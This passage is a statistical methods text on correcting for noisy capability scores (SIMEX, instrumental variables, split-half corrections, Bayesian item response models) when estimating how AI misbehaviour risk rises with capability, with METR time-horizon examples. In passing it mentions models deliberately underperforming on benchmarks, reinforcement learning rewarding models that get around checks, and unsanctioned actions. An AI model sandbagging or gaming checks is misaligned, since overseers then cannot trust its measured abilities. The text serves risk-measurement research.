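Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), Cook and Stefanski introduced it in 1994 for a single predictor with a known error variance. It has four steps:

1. Add random noise to every score, with a variance of half the existing noise variance.
2. Refit the regression, repeat this about 100 times and average the slopes.
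3. Do the same with added noise of 1, 1.5 and 2 times the existing variance.
4. Fit a curve to the average slopes and extend it back to −1, the point at which the added noise would cancel the original noise.

In the running example, the slope is 0.70 with no added noise and falls to 0.61, 0.54, 0.48 and 0.44 as the noise increases. Extending a straight line fitted to these five values back to −1 gives a slope of 0.81. A quadratic curve, which *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) uses, gives 0.92. Of the three, only a curve based on the formula for λ gives the true value of 1.

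Such shortfalls are typical. In simulations of linear and logistic regression, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* found a median bias of −19% for SIMEX and 0.8% for regression calibration. SIMEX was clearly biased when λ was below 0.8. SIMEX also needs the correct noise variance, as *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) stresses, but a variant can use repeated measurements when the noise differs between subjects.

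Regression calibration is the better choice for a simple slope. SIMEX is useful when no formula for the bias exists, because it works with any calculation you can repeat on data with added noise.

### METR's correction for noisy task lengths

In March 2026, METR used SIMEX to estimate how noise in its task lengths affected its time horizons. This noise affects the regression of risk on capability indirectly, through the calculation of the time horizons that serve as capability scores.

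METR's success curves depend on how long each task takes a skilled person. For some tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of times from one or more people. For others, a researcher estimated the time because nobody had attempted or completed the task. METR compared several people's times on the same task and calculated that the logarithm of a single person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78, so 80% of times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the standard deviation is 1.05, so 80% are within a factor of 4.

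This noise flattens the success curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 73% of two-hour tasks and its log-odds of success fall by 0.5 each time the task length doubles. Its 50% horizon is 8 hours and its 80% horizon is 1.17 hours. If noise reduces the curve's slope by a sixth but leaves the success rate at two hours unchanged, the 50% horizon rises to 10.6 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 1.05 hours.

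METR created 200 noisier datasets at each level of added noise, refitted the curves and extrapolated back with an exponential curve. The table shows the results with four versions of the success curve for Claude Opus 4.6, whose uncorrected 50% horizon was 12 hours.

| Success curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7h 38m | −36% | 1h 16m | +9% |
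| Logistic with a maximum success rate of 99.5% | 7h 4m | −37% | 1h 25m | +11% |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 6h 49m | −39% | 1h 14m | +9% |
| Logistic with the same slope for every model | 7h 51m | −6% | 1h 30m | −6% |

The size of the correction depends on whether each AI model's curve can have its own slope. With a common slope, the 50% horizon was about 8 hours 20 minutes before correction, so the correction was smaller. The common-slope version also best predicted success on unseen groups of tasks. After correction, all four estimates of the 50% horizon were within about an hour of each other, which is some evidence that the standard figure of 12 hours was too high.

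METR has strong doubts about the exact numbers. When it added as much noise as it believes the data already contain, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150%. It concluded that the correction might be about 30% but could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Both the amount and the form of the noise are uncertain. For one flexible curve, the method failed because some of the noisier fits never crossed 50%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

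Some errors in the task lengths are also not random. METR (2026) notes that it left out people who failed a task, often for irrelevant reasons, and that counting their time as a minimum would increase the estimated task lengths. Its testers were skilled professionals, but top engineers would be faster. SIMEX can't correct for either choice. METR hopes to model the noise directly with Bayesian methods. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, treats the human times as known and so doesn't model this noise.

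The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so uncorrected horizons exaggerate the gap between the newest models and earlier ones. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is 2.4 doublings before correction and about 1.7 after. If the hazard rates stayed the same, the correction would make a risk slope drawn between these two models 38% steeper. With the common-slope version, the change would be much smaller.

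### The cost in precision

Correction removes bias but adds no information about the relationship between capability and risk. Suppose a modeller fits a slope of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.19, and λ is known to be 0.7. Dividing by λ gives a slope of 1.00 and an interval from 0.30 to 1.70. The estimate and its standard error grow by the same factor, so the p-value does not change. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* also makes the distinction that a correction can undo bias but not variability.

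When λ is estimated, its uncertainty widens the interval further. The interval in this example becomes roughly 0.27 to 1.73 if the standard error of λ is 10% of its value, and 0.09 to 1.91 if it is 30%.

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* gives an example from a study of blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women. Before correction, creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, rose by 1.18 μmol/L for each 10 mm Hg of systolic pressure (interval 0.14 to 2.23). The λ estimated from four readings per woman was 0.6. Regression calibration raised the estimate by 73%, to 2.04, but nearly doubled the width of the interval (0.22 to 4.23). SIMEX gave 1.67 (interval 0.15 to 3.29).

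In a small sample, the corrected slope can be further from the truth on average than the uncorrected one. In the same paper's simulations with 125 subjects, the mean squared error was 0.015 without correction, 0.019 with SIMEX and 0.026 with regression calibration. For a linear regression with a known λ, correction reduces the expected squared error only if the true value of the uncorrected slope is more than

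√((1 + λ) / (1 − λ))

times its standard error. With a λ of 0.7 this threshold is 2.4, which in a sample of twelve models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.60 between score and log hazard. With a λ of 0.9 it is 4.4, or a correlation of about 0.81, because there is less bias to remove.

A modeller who worries more about understating risk than overstating it may still prefer the corrected slope. Without repeated scores, they can show how the corrected slope changes with the assumed noise variance. In the kidney example, assuming a noise variance between 37 and 59 gave corrected estimates from 1.75 to 2.38, well above the uncorrected 1.18. For a fitted risk slope of 0.70, the corrected slope would be 1.17 if λ were 0.6 and 0.78 if λ were 0.9.

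## Instrumental variables and split benchmarks

A modeller who doesn't know how noisy the scores are can still correct the slope with an instrumental variable. This is a second variable, Z, that tracks true capability but shares neither the score's error nor the outcome's. The estimate is

cov(Y, Z) / cov(W, Z).

With the earlier equations for Y and W, the numerator equals β cov(X, Z) + cov(ε, Z) and the denominator equals cov(X, Z) + cov(U, Z). Jerzak and Jessee give three conditions for a valid instrument:

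- Z is correlated with true capability, so cov(X, Z) is not zero.
- Z is unrelated to the error in the score, so cov(U, Z) is zero.
- Z is unrelated to everything else that drives the hazard, so cov(ε, Z) is zero.

The ratio is then β cov(X, Z) / cov(X, Z), or β. An ordinary regression divides by var(W), which includes the noise, but cov(W, Z) excludes it because Z is uncorrelated with the noise. In the running example, suppose Z is a second score with independent errors. Both covariances in the ratio are 1, so the estimated slope is 1. The ordinary regression divides 1 by 1.43 and gets 0.70.

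Noise in the instrument makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and the instrument can use any unit. When the outcome is a count of harmful events, the modeller can predict the score W from the instrument Z and use the predictions in a Poisson regression. This is the same calculation as the simple form of regression calibration, which predicts a second score from the first.

### Weak instruments and small samples

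An instrument is weak if it is only loosely related to the score. The denominator of the ratio is then close to zero, so small sampling errors can make the estimate very large or reverse its sign. If the true correlation between instrument and score were 0.3, there would be about an 18% chance of finding a negative correlation among twelve models.

The usual measure of strength is the F-statistic from a regression of W on Z. With n models and a correlation of r between score and instrument, it is

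F = (n − 2) r² / (1 − r²).

*Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) gives the common rule that an instrument is weak if its F is below 10. Weak instruments produce biased estimates and unreliable confidence intervals. Some economists want an F above 100. The table shows the correlation each standard requires.

| Number of models | Correlation for F = 10 | Correlation for F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
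| 12 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

In the running example, two independent scores have a correlation of 0.70, which falls just short of the lower standard with twelve models. An instrument's squared correlation with the score cannot exceed λ, so meeting the higher standard with twelve models would require a λ of at least 0.91. The uncorrected slope would then be at most 9% too shallow, and the modeller would have little need for an instrument.

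Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, argue that a weak instrument is less of a problem when it is the only one used. As the instrument weakens, the median estimate moves toward the uncorrected slope, but the confidence interval widens accordingly. They calculate that a 95% interval contains the true slope at least 90% of the time, however weak the instrument, as long as the errors in the two stages of the calculation have a correlation of no more than 0.76. In the running example, that correlation is about 0.4 if other influences on log hazard have a variance of 1.

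They also find that discarding instruments with a low F makes the bias worse. Checking only that the instrument's correlation with the score has the expected sign roughly halves the median bias and leaves the intervals as reliable as before. But their results assume that the estimated covariances are normally distributed, which may not be true with only 10 to 25 models, especially if one or two have extreme scores.

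Instrumental variables can correct for attenuation and still give an interval too wide to be useful. Van Kippersluis, Biroli and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices*, simulated studies that predict a trait from a genetic index, a weighted sum of many small genetic effects. The true slope was 0.5. With a very noisy index and 1,000 people, the ordinary estimate was 0.209, with an interval from 0.147 to 0.271. The instrumental estimate was 0.522, with an interval from 0.015 to 1.029. The instrumental interval includes the true slope, which the narrower ordinary interval misses, but it also includes values from almost zero to about twice the true slope.

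Economists disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile. In the simulations in *Embrace the Noise* (Dong and Millimet, 2023), ordinary regression had a smaller typical error than the instrumental estimate in every case with an F of about 10, for samples from 500 to 100,000. The setup favoured ordinary regression, because at most about a fifth of the observations were badly mismeasured and the rest had a λ of 0.95 or more. The simulated data therefore resemble a wide sample of AI models more than a sample of frontier models.

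### Training compute and release date

Training compute and release date are attractive instruments because both correlate strongly with general capability and neither comes from a benchmark, so luck in a test run doesn't affect either. Compute figures are often rough estimates, but this does no harm unless analysts inferred them from the benchmark scores. Both instruments are weaker among frontier models of similar size and age.

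The third condition is the main problem, because developers change their training methods over time and spend additional compute on different kinds of training. More safety training could reduce misbehaviour at a given level of capability, while more reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks could increase it by rewarding models that get around the checks. Huang and colleagues found that extended reasoning strengthened misaligned motives in several Qwen models, which suggests that such side effects are real.

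If each unit of the instrument changes log hazard by γ through such a side route and capability by π, the estimated slope is

β + γ/π.

In the earlier example, better safeguards reduced log hazard by 0.3 a year. Using release date as the instrument there gives a slope of 0.7, the same as guessing capability from the date. If capability rose by half a unit a year instead of one, the estimate would fall to 0.4, because a weaker link between the instrument and capability magnifies the bias from even a small link to hazard through something else.

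More data do not remove the bias that arises when an instrument affects the outcome directly. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated an instrument with a small direct effect, a γ of 0.05, while holding F at 100. The bias rose from 0.052 with 100 observations to 0.398 with 10,000, because a larger sample can reach the same F with a weaker instrument (a smaller π). F measures only the link between the instrument and the score, so a high F is no evidence that the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome.

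Compute is probably most credible as an instrument when the modeller compares models of different sizes that one developer released together, because their training methods are more alike. However, developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. This design uses only differences within families, so it needs many families. A single slope may not describe all of them, since misbehaviour rose with size in gpt-oss and fell in Qwen3.6 in the earlier comparisons.

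### A second benchmark or half the questions

A second benchmark is usually a stronger instrument than compute or date, but its errors may be correlated with those in the first. Both benchmarks may use a scaffold that suits one company's models. A developer may have trained on material resembling both, or a model may deliberately underperform on both. Any error the two scores share adds to cov(W, Z), so some attenuation remains.

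The score on a random half of the questions is the easiest instrument to obtain, since the modeller needs only the existing results for each question. The two halves' scores have independent run-to-run noise, but they share everything else about the test, including the prompt, scaffold, grader and computing budget.

The table applies several designs to the running example, in which run-to-run variation contributes 0.20 to the noise variance, prompts 0.08 and scaffolds 0.15. The calculations assume that a prompt or scaffold that favours a model in one test favours it equally in the other. In the last two rows, a low computing budget shrinks each true difference in capability to 0.625 of its size, and the two scores share no other error.

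| Score (W) | Instrument (Z) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | Second benchmark, different prompt and scaffold | 1.00 |
| First benchmark | Second benchmark, same scaffold | 0.87 |
| First benchmark | Second benchmark, same prompt and scaffold | 0.81 |
| Half the questions | Other half, same prompt and scaffold | 0.81 |
| Half the questions | Other half, different prompt and scaffold | 1.00 |
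| Low-budget score | Another low-budget score | 1.60 |
| High-budget score | Low-budget score | 1.00 |

Giving each half of a benchmark its own prompt and scaffold removes the shared error without extra runs. The last two rows differ because compression in W steepens the slope, while compression in the instrument Z cancels out of the ratio. An evaluator who can run only one fully elicited test per model should therefore use that score as W and a less fully elicited test as Z. This works only if the shortfall in the second test's scores is unrelated to the hazard.

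Using two benchmarks that measure different skills can make the estimate too steep. Epoch AI found that Claude models tend to do better on software and worse on mathematics than their general capability suggests. If a modeller uses a software score as W and a mathematics score as Z, the errors in the two scores tend to have opposite signs for these models, which reduces the denominator. With a covariance of −0.1 between the errors, the slope in the running example would be 1.11.

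The estimate also overshoots if the instrument measures a skill that the hazard requires. A hacking benchmark is a poor instrument for general capability when the hazard is unauthorised hacking, because models that are better at hacking than others of the same general capability would also be more hazardous. For that hazard, it would be better to define true capability as hacking skill and use two hacking tests.

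### Two noisy scores as instruments for each other

When two scores are of the same kind, the choice of which to use as the predictor and which as the instrument is arbitrary. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) presents a method called obviously related instrumental variables, which uses each score in both roles. The modeller enters every AI model twice, once with the first score as the predictor W and the second as the instrument Z, and once with the scores swapped. The result is in effect an average of the two instrumental variable estimates. The standard errors have to account for each model appearing twice, or they will be calculated as if the sample were twice as large.

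They applied their techniques to repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, which substantially changed the results of three classic experiments. Van Kippersluis and colleagues used the same method on real data from siblings in UK Biobank. It raised the slope of educational attainment on a genetic index by 22%, and that of height by 12%, compared with an index built from all the available data.

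A modeller with two scores could also average them and accept the attenuation that remains. The table compares the options in the running example, again assuming that other influences on log hazard have a variance of 1. Typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes bias and random variation. The figures come from large-sample formulas, including Dong and Millimet's for a single instrument. With twelve models, the true errors would be larger, particularly for the two instrumental methods.

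| Method | Typical error, 12 models | Typical error, 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no correction | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| One score, with the other as its instrument | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average of both scores, no correction | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Each score as an instrument for the other | 0.37 | 0.25 |

With a dozen models, averaging the scores gives the most accurate slope, though it is still 18% too shallow on average. The mutual-instrument method becomes more accurate at about 21 models. A modeller who mainly wants to avoid understating risk might choose the mutual-instrument method even with fewer models.

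### Two language models as independent judges

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, applied the mutual-instrument idea to scores produced by language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18,796 job tasks by how much generative AI could help a person do them, and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated a fifth of the tasks. Espinal Maya averaged the ratings by occupation and related them to wages in a sample of 53,837. The slope was 0.080 with Haiku's scores alone and 0.100 with Sonnet's scores as the instrument.

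The 25% increase falls short of confirming that the errors are classical, though Espinal Maya presents it as confirmation. The paper's λ estimate of 0.88 would imply a corrected slope of only 0.091, and the correlation of 0.73 between the two models' occupation scores would imply about 0.110. The regression also included a second term involving the AI score. The mutual-instrument method lowered that term's coefficient from 0.048 to 0.041, further from the 0.234 that an outside instrument had given.

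The larger doubt is whether two Claude models make independent errors. On 114 tasks rated by three models, Haiku's and Sonnet's ratings correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.41 and 0.31 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments because they agree more closely. But agreement could come from shared errors as easily as from accuracy, and shared errors would also raise F, which was 111,917 in this study.

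GPT-4o mini may be a poor judge. But if all three models had independent errors, the three correlations would imply a reliability of 1.02 for Haiku, which is above the maximum of 1. Sampling error could explain the excess, but Haiku's scores would then have almost no error, leaving almost no attenuation to correct. It seems more likely that the two Claude models share errors. In the running example, if half of the error variance were common to both scores, the method would raise the slope from 0.70 to only 0.82.

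*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are substantially more correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Using a judge from another company helps but may not be enough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those for human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

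For AI capability, this matters most when language models grade the answers. Two models from the same company might share a preference for a certain style of answer. A human grader or a program that checks answers would be a better source for the second score.

### Splitting the sample instead of the test

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, create an instrument without scoring any item twice. They randomly split the observations, such as speeches or news articles, into two groups, match each item in the first group with the most similar item in the second, and use the matched item's score as the instrument. Similar items should have similar true values, but the errors in their scores should be unrelated.

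They reanalysed a study of 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments. The study had used a statistical model to rate how closely each speech's language matched topics associated with women. In the reanalysis, the coefficient for applause went from −0.100 to −0.138. A λ of about 0.72 would produce a change of that size.

The method fails when similar items share errors. In simulations with 20,000 documents and a medium amount of independent noise, the instrument reduced the typical error from 0.68 to 0.17. When the noise came from a disturbance common to all the documents, it reduced the typical error only from 1.01 to 0.92. The instrument can also increase the error when there is little noise to remove, as it did in simulations with 5,000 documents, where the typical error rose from 0.18 to 0.25.

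This approach suits large collections of text better than comparisons of AI models. Twelve models would make only six pairs, and a model's closest match would usually come from the same developer. The two models may then share both scoring errors and the training methods that affect their hazard rates. Splitting the questions keeps every model in the regression and compares each with itself.

### Scores rescaled to unit variance

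Modellers often standardise a capability index, rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Espinal Maya recommends this because it removes differences in how generously two judges score. Jerzak and Jessee show that it also changes the correction for measurement error.

In the running example, true capability has a standard deviation of 1, but noise raises the standard deviation of the raw scores to 1/√λ, or 1.20. Standardising multiplies the scores by √λ, which multiplies any slope fitted to them by 1/√λ. The ordinary slope therefore rises from λβ to √λ β, and the instrumental estimate, which was correct on the raw scores, rises from β to β/√λ.

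| Estimate | Raw scores | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Instrumental variable | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| True slope per standard deviation of capability | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To correct the slope, Jerzak and Jessee split the questions into two halves and calculate a standardised score from each. The correlation between the two scores estimates λ for a half-length test. Dividing the ordinary slope on a half by the square root of that correlation gives the corrected slope, as does multiplying the instrumental estimate by the same square root. They average the results from the two halves, repeat the calculation for other splits and take the median. To measure the uncertainty, they repeat the whole procedure on resampled data.

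The λ in this correction is the reliability of the half-length test, which is noisier than the full one. If all the noise in the running example averages out over questions, a λ of 0.70 for the full test means 0.54 for each half. The ordinary slope on a half is then 0.73, and dividing it by √0.54 gives 1.00. Dividing the full test's slope of 0.84 by √0.54 would give 1.14, which is too high. The two halves may differ in reliability, but Jerzak and Jessee calculate that averaging over both keeps the resulting bias below about 1% in nearly all plausible cases.

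They tried the methods on a survey of 3,059 Americans, relating political knowledge to the belief that voting is a duty. Four factual questions measured knowledge, and one pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.25 with the other pair. The ordinary slope was 0.42, the split-half correction gave 0.62 and the uncorrected instrumental estimate was 1.27. (The method of composition, which repeats the regression on random draws of each person's estimated knowledge, flattened the slope further, to 0.20.)

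Such a large correction is unlikely for a wide sample of AI models on a long benchmark. US senators are a closer comparison, since researchers estimate their ideology from hundreds of votes. Their scores from two successive sessions had a correlation of 0.99, so the correction was less than 1%. Jerzak and Jessee's simulations also used at least 100 people. With only a dozen AI models, trying many splits reduces the random variation from how the questions are divided, but not from which models are in the sample.

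The slope of 1.20 is correct for a forecast that uses a trend in the same standardised scores, but it is too high as the effect of one standard deviation of true capability. If true capability rises by one standard deviation a year, the standardised score rises by only 0.84, and multiplying by 1.20 gives the correct rise of 1 in log hazard. Multiplying the same trend by the split-half slope of 1.00 would understate the yearly rise in log hazard by 16%.

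## Bayesian models that treat capability as unknown

All the corrections so far start from a capability score and then allow for its error. A modeller can also skip the score and estimate true capability and the risk slope together, from the individual test answers and the counts of harmful events. A Bayesian version of this joint model treats each AI model's true capability as an unknown and gives a range of plausible values for every unknown, including the slope.

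### The three parts of a joint model

The first part describes the tests. Let X_i be the true capability of AI model i, and d_j the difficulty of question j. Then

log-odds that AI model i solves question j = a_j (X_i − d_j).

An AI model has a 50% chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The question's discrimination, a_j, sets how sharply that chance rises with capability. A question with a wrong answer key would have a discrimination near zero, so it would barely affect the estimates of capability. Educational testers have used this equation since the 1960s and call the approach item response theory.

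The second part describes the hazard. The number of harmful events in n_i runs follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of

n_i × exp(α + βX_i + ε_i).

Because the same X_i appears in both equations, the test results help estimate the slope β. As before, ε_i covers the other influences on the hazard. It is normally distributed with standard deviation τ.

The third part consists of priors, which state how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data:

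- X_i is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- Every a_j is positive.
- β is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- α, τ and the difficulties have broad priors of their own.

The model needs priors on X_i and a_j because the test answers alone don't determine the scale of capability. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted answers unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every a_j would also leave them unchanged, but it would halve β. With the standard deviation of X_i set to 1, β is the change in log hazard per standard deviation of true capability, as in the running example. Requiring the discriminations a_j to be positive ensures that a higher X_i means a stronger AI model.

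The data for the first part form a table with a row for each system and a column for each question, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* calls a response matrix. These tables often have gaps. LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, has results for 72 AI models, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled because older AI models took earlier versions of the test. A simple average would be inflated for an AI model that took an easier version, whereas the joint model accounts for the difficulty of the questions each AI model attempted.

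If only overall scores are available, a modeller can replace the first equation with a normal distribution for each score, with mean X_i and standard deviation equal to the published standard error. This loses some of the advantages described below.

### How uncertainty about capability reaches the slope

Software for fitting these models draws thousands of combinations of values, each containing a capability for every AI model, a difficulty for every question and a value for the slope β. The probability of drawing a combination is proportional to how well it fits the data and the priors. In some combinations, the top scorer has a capability that matches its score and the slope is shallow. In others, luck raised its score, so its capability is closer to the average and the slope must be steeper to produce the same hazard rates. The spread of β across all the combinations therefore includes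 the uncertainty about capability, and noise in the tests does not bias its centre toward zero.

The hazard counts also inform the capability estimates. In the running example, an AI model with a score of 3 has an expected true capability of 2.1. If τ is 1 and the hazard rate is known precisely, the joint estimate rises to 2.3 when that rate is typical of a capability of 3 and falls to 1.8 when it is typical of a capability of 1.

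Fitting all the AI models together also separates the errors they share from those specific to each. METR (2026) estimates each time horizon separately, with its own confidence interval. Copying these intervals into a regression would treat the error from an unusually easy set of tasks as separate for each AI model. In a joint model fitted to the task results, the task difficulties absorb most of that error, and the gaps between AI models, which determine β, hardly change. Earlier, uncertainty about how much of the error was shared left λ anywhere from 0.38 to 0.71 for recent frontier models.

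### Terms for prompts, runs and token budgets

A modeller can extend the first equation to cover the conditions of the test:

a_j (X_i + P_ik + S_im + G_i t − d_j).

P_ik is the advantage that prompt k gives to AI model i, and S_im is the advantage that scaffold m gives it. Both average zero across AI models, and the data determine how much they vary. The equation doesn't need a separate term for run-to-run variance because it already gives the probability of success on each attempt. An extra term is useful only if something, such as a slow server, affects a whole run.

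Hardy and colleagues analyzed agent leaderboards using a similar equation, with terms for models, tasks, scaffolds and each pairing of the three. Few systems had attempted the same task twice, so the researchers could not tell whether a particular model and scaffold suited a particular task or had succeeded by chance.

The last term, G_i t, allows for limited computation. Here t is the number of doublings by which the token budget exceeds the chosen standard, and G_i is the gain from each doubling. If stronger AI models gain more, then G_i = g₀ + g₁X_i. At 2.5 million tokens, with 50 million as the standard, t is −4.3 and the share of each true difference that survives in the results is

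b = 1 − 4.3g₁.

The earlier b of 0.625 corresponds to a g₁ of 0.087. Each doubling of the budget then raises measured capability by 0.087 more for an AI model that is one standard deviation stronger than another.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) included a comparable term for reasoning effort in *HiBayES*, AISI's framework for Bayesian analysis of evaluations. They analysed 11,650 attempts by four AI models at the 165 tasks in GAIA and estimated a separate effect of reasoning effort for each AI model at each level of difficulty. The AI models solved most tasks either every time or never, so the researchers gave each task its own success rate. Treating all attempts as independent would have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

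### Two-stage shortcuts

Joint fitting requires the individual answers and a full statistical model of both the tests and the hazard. Researchers often estimate capability first and pass the results to a separate regression, and the slope depends heavily on which results they pass.

The method of composition, a popular shortcut in political science, tries to carry uncertainty about the hidden trait into the regression. The researcher draws a plausible value of the trait for each subject, given only the test results, and runs the regression on the drawn values. They repeat this many times and pool the slopes. V-Dem, a project that measures democracy around the world, publishes draws that researchers can use this way.

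Jerzak and Jessee show that this flattens the slope further than ignoring the error and plugging in a single standardised score. In the running example, true capability given a score W is normal with a mean of λW and a variance of 1 − λ. A draw is therefore

X* = λW + e,

where e is random and unrelated to the hazard. The variance of W is 1/λ, so the variance of X* is λ + (1 − λ), or 1. Its covariance with log hazard is λβ, because e contributes nothing. The fitted slope is λβ, or 0.70.

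If the modeller uses the mean, λW, and leaves it unstandardised, the covariance is still λβ but the variance is only λ, so the slope is β, or 1.00. This is equivalent to regression calibration.

| Value used for capability | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.70 |
| Standardised score | 0.84 |
| Random draw around the raw score | 0.54 |
| Random draw given the score | 0.70 |
| Mean given the score, unstandardised | 1.00 |
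| Random draw given the score and the hazard data | 1.00 |

The third row shows an easy mistake to make with a published index. A modeller who redraws each score from its confidence interval and refits the regression adds more noise to scores that are already noisy. The last row is the joint model, in which the draws take account of the hazard data. These draws have the same relationship with the hazard as true capability does, so measurement error does not flatten the slope.

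Jerzak and Jessee confirmed the pattern in simulations based on a survey about policy and voting. The true slope was 0.40, and with six questions per person, the ordinary regression estimate was off by about 0.10. The method of composition did worse than ordinary regression in every case, while joint estimation and their own split-half correction came close to the true slope.

When the relationship is a straight line and λ is known, regressing on the unstandardised means gives the same slope as a joint model and is much simpler. A joint model is more useful when the hazard is common and the curve is S-shaped. In the earlier example with a true log-odds slope of 3, calibration gave about 2.2, but a correctly specified joint model would recover 3. The joint model's interval for β also includes the uncertainty about λ, which a regression on the means omits.

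### Bayesian models of AI evaluations

AISI has used HiBayES to model both capability test scores (Luettgau and colleagues) and unsanctioned actions (Järviniemi and colleagues), but in separate studies. A modeller could link the two by replacing the intercept for each pairing of AI model i and environment E with α_E + βX_i + ε_iE, where α_E is the general level of misbehaviour in the environment, X_i is the AI model's capability, β is how much misbehaviour changes with capability, and ε_iE is the remaining variation. Test scores would be used to estimate X_i, and the intercepts, which AISI treated as a nuisance, would provide the information about β.

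Some evidence suggests that these methods suit the small datasets that expensive evaluations produce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared HiBayES with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agentic benchmark, HiBayES's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that kept related results together. The US standards agency NIST found that a related class of models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. NIST adds that these models rest on more assumptions, some of which analysts can check.

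The most detailed public example is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which applies item response theory to METR's task results. It models each task's difficulty as depending on how long the task takes people, plus a random part. The random part is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

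The meaning of an 80% time horizon depends on how this spread is treated. In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random from those of the same length. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long for practical purposes.

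METR staff replied that their method was already closer to the random-task definition, because it fits each curve to all the tasks of a given length. The reanalysis's author accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the horizon for an average task. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which also used the random-task definition, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated noise as difficulty. The reanalysis had combined tasks that people had completed and tasks whose length was only estimated, and only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times.

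Two Bayesian models of much the same benchmark can give estimates of the level of capability that differ by a factor of ten or more. A factor that applies to every AI model shifts all the log horizons equally, so this difference affects the risk slope less than its size suggests. The reanalysis also found that the choice of definition moved its forecasts by only about one to two years, depending on the trend.

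The reanalysis treated the human times as exact, and its author points out that this makes its intervals too narrow. A later extension used METR's records of individual human attempts to model the times as well. The errors had heavier tails than the log-normal distribution METR assumed in its SIMEX analysis, so a few task lengths may be badly wrong. A wider prior for the error in the estimated lengths hardly changed the results. METR has not thoroughly explored fully Bayesian versions, but thinks they are relatively unlikely to move its estimates outside the published intervals.

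In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a latent-variable model to study a different relationship. They analysed more than 4,000 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on six benchmarks. One layer of the latent-variable model infers a general ability and six benchmark-specific abilities from the AI models' answers. A second layer relates those abilities to the number of parameters, the type of post-training and the contributor who submitted the AI model.

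Capability is the outcome in that study, so random noise in the scores doesn't attenuate the slope in the way described here. The study does report a "reliability" of 0.53 for the slope of benchmark scores on size, but this is a different quantity from λ. It equals

(average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slope between contexts).

The contexts are benchmarks, contributors, architectures, types of post-training and their combinations. A value of 0.53 means that the benefit of size varies across these contexts by nearly as much as its average. A related measure for the general ability was 0.97. A risk modeller who mistook 0.53 for λ would multiply the risk slope by 1.9 without justification.

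### Priors when there are few AI models

With a dozen AI models, the prior on β can change the estimated slope as much as measurement error does. The table shows the running example under four normal priors, each centred on zero. The assumptions are that λ is known, other influences on log hazard have a variance of 1, and the data alone would give a corrected slope of exactly 1.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated slope, 12 AI models | Estimated slope, 120 AI models |
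|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With twelve AI models, a prior standard deviation of 0.5 on the slope reduces the estimate to 0.62, lower than the 0.70 that an ordinary regression would give with no correction. The prior would therefore put back all the attenuation that the joint model had removed. A modeller might still choose it out of caution, because it may look reasonable to assume a 95% chance that one standard deviation of capability multiplies the hazard by between 0.4 and 2.7.

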